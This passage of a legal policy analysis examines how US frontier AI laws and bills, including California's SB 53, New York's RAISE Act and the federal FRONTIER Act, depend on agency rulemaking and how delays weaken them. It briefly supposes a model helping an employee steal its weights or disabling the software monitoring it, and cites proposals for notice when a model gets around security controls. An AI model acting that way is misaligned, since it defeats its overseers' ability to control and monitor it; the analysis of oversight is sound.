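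The FTC would have difficulty acting against the risk of a rare catastrophe because it would have to persuade a judge that the injury was "likely". Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which would be serious for any consumer product, but in 499 years out of 500 no such attack happens. In its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the FTC argued that a low probability can be enough if the potential harm is large. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted that "likely" could mean this. In 2018 it struck down the FTC's order for a different reason, which was that the order told LabMD to adopt a reasonable security program without saying what that meant. An order telling a developer to make its model reasonably safe would probably have the same defect.

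Section 5 hardly applies to what happens inside an AI laboratory. A company that is still training a model hasn't sold it to anyone, and it can't mislead consumers about a product it hasn't mentioned. Suppose the model helped an employee steal its weights, or disabled the software monitoring it. The FTC might have a case if the company had advertised its security, since Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the agency can police such claims. Otherwise the FTC would have to wait until the danger reached consumers.

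The FTC could still order developers to hand over the results of their internal safety tests, even if it suspected none of them of breaking the law. It would use the same power that lets it investigate lock makers. This may be its most useful power over unreleased models, because it doesn't require that anyone was injured or that the developer made a promise. But the FTC could not use it to stop a training run or a release, and the commissioners would have to want to use it. The current leadership, which had "no appetite" for AI rules, has so far focused elsewhere.

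## Legislation, and how AI safety bills divide the work

Section 5 gives the FTC no good way to stop the release of a dangerous model or to act on what happens inside a laboratory. A legislature can do both by statute, without a proposed rule, a comment period or a majority of commissioners. Several states have done this for AI, and members of Congress introduced competing bills in 2026. These laws avoid some of the delays of rulemaking but create others. Some take effect late, some depend on a definition that an agency has to supply, and some set a threshold that only another statute can change.

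### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the Commerce Department's stalled reporting rule. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

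The legislature left little to later rulemaking. The emergency services office had to set up a channel for reports. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

SB 53 could start quickly because it doesn't define what counts as safe. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish the company for breaking its promises. This avoids a weakness of the FTC's deception theory, which requires proof that the promise mattered to customers. But a company can still promise very little, and it may be hard to tell whether it has kept its word. Brundage (2026), a paper on frontier AI, warns that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" developers' safety claims.

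New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, but the duties in the statute apply even if it writes none. Illinois enacted a third frontier law in July 2026. It includes outside audits, and its disclosure duties also begin in January 2027.

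Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The attorney general was to enforce it and could choose to write rules. Legislators first set a start date of February 2026, more than 20 months after the governor signed the act, and then postponed it to June 30, 2026. Before then, the Justice Department intervened in court against the act. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and that the court blocked it three days later. Legislators repealed the act in May 2026. Mills describes the replacement, due to start in January 2027, as narrower and without the original requirement for risk management programs.

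Colorado's duties didn't depend on any rule, but the long wait gave opponents the same opportunity as a long rulemaking would have. California's 94-day wait gave opponents much less. Timing can't explain everything, though, because Colorado's act covered any business that used AI to choose employees or borrowers, while SB 53 covers a few companies. One of them, OpenAI, has since asked legislators to strengthen it.

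### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier model provisions as the most important for many developers. In July the sponsors introduced a 74-page bill on frontier models alone, the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

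The bill sets three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a *very large* one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

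| Duty in the FRONTIER Act | Who must comply | When it starts | What it needs from Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Every frontier developer | On enactment | Nothing |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that threatens lives | Every frontier developer | On enactment | Nothing |
| Report serious incidents to Commerce within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | When Commerce opens a channel | A reporting channel, due in 180 days |
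| Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor | Large developers | After one year | Nothing, though Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days |
| Register with Commerce | Large developers | After one year | A form and a fee |
| Hire a licensed verifier | Very large developers | One year after Commerce licenses the first verifier | Licensing rules, due in 180 days, and then a license |

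The auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. California's law lacks the second check. That check and the 72-hour incident reports could be delayed indefinitely, because neither can start until Commerce acts.

Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules and would have to use ordinary notice and comment. White House review averaged 48 days under the first President Bush. At that pace, reviewing the proposal and the final text would take 96 days, and a 30-day public comment period would leave Commerce 54 days to design the licensing system, draft the rules and answer the comments. The FTC's quickest recent rule took 14 months from proposal to final text.

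If the President signed the bill on February 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on July 31. If they came 508 days late, the average that Wu cites for significant rules, Commerce would finish on December 20, 2028, a month before the next inauguration. If the first license then took three months, the largest developers would not need a verifier until March 2030. New leaders at Commerce could block that requirement by licensing nobody, and the bill has no fallback. An organization waiting for a license could probably sue Commerce for missing the deadline, since the delay would be losing it business, whereas nobody has an obvious reason to sue over the late cyber incident rule.

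The bill has some less visible gaps. State attorneys general could sue developers only after opting in under regulations that Commerce *may* write, with no deadline. If Commerce wrote none, it could dispute their right to sue. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says developers' frameworks must conform to Commerce's minimum requirements. But the penalties apply to violations of Section 4, whose list of what a framework must contain doesn't mention those requirements. A developer that satisfied the list but ignored the requirements could argue that it owed no penalty, and a judge would decide without deferring to Commerce.

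The ban on state laws has no such delay. States could no longer enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's framework requirement would therefore lapse on the day the President signed the bill, a year before the federal one took effect. A court might read "new" to protect state laws already in force, but that would defeat the sponsors' purpose, and the wording would lead to lawsuits.

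Commerce could use the bill's strongest power without issuing a regulation. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A first order could last 45 days. During that time, the developer could get a hearing at Commerce but could go to court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

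This procedure is much fairer than Lutnick's 90-minute letter to Anthropic. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says it is a serious problem for the government to use ill-fitting older powers without due process for the company, and that Congress should fix this soon. But the Secretary would never have to use the new power, even if a verifier reported an imminent danger.

### Other federal proposals

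The American AI Security Act would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access before any release, so that it could test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on September 18, 2026. The NSA already runs the classified benchmarks for the voluntary program, so it could start sooner than a new office, but someone would still have to decide which models the bill covers.

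Senator Josh Hawley introduced a stricter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. PYMNTS reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the program's criteria. Almost a year later, Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

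A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give AI developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The duty depends entirely on the Commerce Department, which would first have to consult developers and decide which models are covered and how serious an incident must be. Congress left similar choices to CISA in the cyber incident law, and companies still have no duty to report under it.

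On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to pass AI safety legislation before it adjourned (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its list included common testing protocols, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behavior, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory alignment tests before release. OpenAI had released a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in June. A mandatory test needs a pass mark, and the September list leaves open who would set it. Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind.

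Anthropic has drafted a bill. Politico obtained the text, and the newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarized the reporting. Under the bill, the government could block a release only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the scale in the FRONTIER Act, and only a federal judge could order the halt. In November, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, outlined broader legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

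Another November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear and biological safety. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard, and each category has its own safeguards. The framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies write a similar scale for AI within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The plan for the scale has no fallback if the agencies miss the six-month deadline.

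In the table, a dash marks a point that public accounts of the bill leave open.

| Law or proposal | Binds without an agency rule | Waits for an agency | Agency's deadline | If the agency is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frameworks, release reports, incident reports | Only a reporting channel | None | Frameworks and release reports still bind |
| New York RAISE Act | Frameworks and incident reports, from 2027 | Any further rules | None | Statutory duties still bind |
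| Colorado AI Act (repealed) | Reasonable care against discrimination | Optional rules | None | Statutory duties would have applied |
| FRONTIER Act | Release reports; frameworks and audits after a year; emergency orders | Licensed verifiers; minimum contents of frameworks; incident channel | 180 days | Verifier duty and 72-hour incident reports don't start |
| American AI Security Act | NSA access before release | – | – | – |
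| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban on release without approval | Criteria for approval | – | The ban might block every new model |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nothing | Which models and incidents count | – | Nobody has to report |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge's power to halt a release | Registration of evaluators | – | – |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nothing that depends on the hazard scale | Hazard levels and matching safeguards | Six months | No fallback |

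OpenAI's September list and Amodei's essay are missing from the table because neither is detailed enough to show which duties would need a rule.

### After the midterms

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows no action on that bill since July 23, when the House sent it to two committees. All of the bills will expire in January 2027, when the new Congress begins and Democrats, who won both houses in November, take control.

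That probably makes it harder to keep the ban on state laws. DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Great American AI Act within hours of its release. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for a federal floor that states could exceed, with standards set by the government, not the companies. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue for uniform rules instead of fifty different sets. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that this one dispute could derail legislation the country needs. The same dispute helped kill the 2022 privacy bill.

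Some lawmakers are still interested in a deal. Before the elections, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI governance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). On November 19, a group of House members started an AI safety caucus. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Moran, whose incident reporting bill would leave much to Commerce, is one of the caucus's three chairs.

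President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode a veto. David Sacks, one of his advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Even if Trump signed a bill, his appointees would write the first rules under it, so a Democratic Congress would have good reason to put most of the requirements in the bill itself.

### Drafting against delay

The simplest protection against stalled rulemaking is a statutory duty that takes effect early and needs no agency rule. California's law is the best evidence for this approach, but it shows only that such a duty can take effect. The law is too new to show whether it makes models safer. The main objection is that legislators can impose a duty this way only if they can describe it in advance. They could describe a duty to publish a framework and follow it, but not a good test for whether a model helps people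 make biological weapons. A poor test would have bound everyone until legislators amended the law.

Congress can also write a "hammer," a default that applies if the agency is late, which would push the Household Devices Commission to finish its lock rule. In 1984 Congress scheduled a series of bans on disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land, each covering a group of wastes unless the EPA set treatment standards for that group by a fixed date. The EPA finished the last standards in May 1990, the month the final ban was due. Unlike most regulated companies, those that produced the waste wanted the standards on time. The approach wasn't a complete success, because a lack of treatment plants forced the EPA to postpone the ban for some wastes by up to two years.

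A shortage of qualified verifiers could cause the same trouble for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire one starts only when Commerce has licensed a verifier that can take on a client, which already allows for a shortage. The bill also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor after a year, whether or not Commerce has acted. As a default, Congress could provide that, until a licensed verifier exists, the auditor also judges whether the framework is adequate.

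Congress could set a stronger default by delaying the ban on state laws until Commerce licenses its first verifier. Developers who want a single national standard would then press Commerce to hurry. They would reasonably object that, until then, they had to comply with both federal and state law.

Hawley's bill shows the danger of a harsh default. If nobody could release a model until it met the program's criteria, and a funding lapse left the program without any, a literal reading would stop every release in the country. Congress would probably lift such a ban within weeks. The FRONTIER Act may accidentally create a smaller version of this problem, since a large developer could not lawfully operate a model without filing a registration form that Commerce has to design. If Commerce had not produced the form, a judge would be unlikely to shut down the industry.

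Congress could also give Commerce *interim final authority*, the kind BIS used for its November chip rule. The FRONTIER Act instead requires notice and comment for every regulation, though it does so by reference to Section 553, which includes the good cause exception. Commerce could argue that 180 days was too short for comments, as some agencies have done successfully, but it would risk a lawsuit. Express permission from Congress would be safer, but rules would lose scrutiny and stability, as they already have in export controls. Congress could limit these losses by making an interim rule expire after, say, 18 months unless the agency answered the comments and issued a final version.

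The fourth device is to rely on outside standards. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". A verifier could change its tests in an afternoon, without a rulemaking. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. Brookings also published an argument for standards written jointly by industry and civil society, with certified outside auditors and criminal penalties for serious violations.

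Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to any system that lets companies set their own rules, and the bill's use of verifiers could come close to that. The top tier contains only a few developers, so a verifier with three clients would lose a third of its income by offending one. Commerce's conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to prevent this, but they are among the regulations that could stall. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone proved willful misconduct.

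The test verifiers would apply is also loose. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model described earlier, with a 1 in 500 yearly chance of enabling a mass attack, would cause 100 expected deaths a year. At $13 million a life, roughly the value federal agencies use, the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year. If the model brought $2 billion a year in benefits, a verifier who simply compared the two figures would approve it. Another might refuse because most people would not accept that risk in exchange for somewhat better software. The bill leaves that choice to the verifier unless Commerce settles it in the licensing rules.

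The last device, examiners who work inside the laboratories, appears in both Amodei's outline and the November framework. The framework cites the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. An examiner can see a problem before anyone has written a rule about it, and before the company releases anything, when Section 5 hardly applies.

But examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough. Examiners also need a standard to hold a company to, so the framework's examiners would be of limited use until its hazard scale existed. The government would have to compete for people who understand frontier models with companies that pay far more. And since the Supreme Court's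 2026 ruling on removal, a President who disliked the examiners' findings could replace the officials they report to.

### How quickly an AI statute ages

Critics of legislation argue that a statute locks in whatever worried its drafters that year. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, offers some support. It does not require developers to disclose how much of the work of building new AI is done by AI. By late October, Americans for Responsible Innovation was proposing that disclosure (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*), and in November Amodei wanted a waiting period before a much stronger model helped to build its successor. The bill also seems to have been drafted in a hurry, since it repeatedly cites lettered subsections of its definitions, which are numbered. Judges can work around wrong cross-references, but not around a bad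 threshold.

The bill would let Commerce raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so the agency could only use this power to spare developers, such as small ones that crossed the threshold by accident. In the earlier illustration of an aging threshold, a company could match today's leading model with about 10²⁵ operations after two years. The bill would impose no duties on that company, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it, however dangerous its model was. Letting Commerce also lower the threshold would be an easy improvement, though industry would fear that the agency could then extend the law to everyone.

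Many people would drop computing thresholds altogether. Brookings published a criticism of measures based purely on computing power, OpenAI asked Congress for regulation based on capability, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI without any fixed threshold for computing power. A capability threshold would stay useful longer, but its supporters seldom mention that somebody, usually an agency with a deadline, has to design a test before the law can bind anyone. A computing threshold binds on the first day because developers can count their own operations. Legislators could use both, with a crude computing threshold that applies immediately and a capability test that replaces it when ready.

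Amending a federal statute is also slow. The FTC lost its main way of recovering consumers' money in 2021 and has asked Congress to restore it, but Congress has not done so. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments make policy "openly and repeatedly", with consensus safeguards now and stronger ones as AI improves. That is sensible advice for a legislature that returns to a subject often, but Congress did not do that for privacy.

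State legislatures do revisit their AI laws. In September 2026, less than a year after SB 53 became law, Newsom signed two more of the AI bills that OpenAI had supported, and ten days later he ordered work on independent oversight and a possible "kill switch". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states work out a national baseline for Congress to adopt later. The FRONTIER Act would adopt much of California's baseline and then stop states from improving it, leaving the country dependent on Commerce and Congress to correct any mistake.
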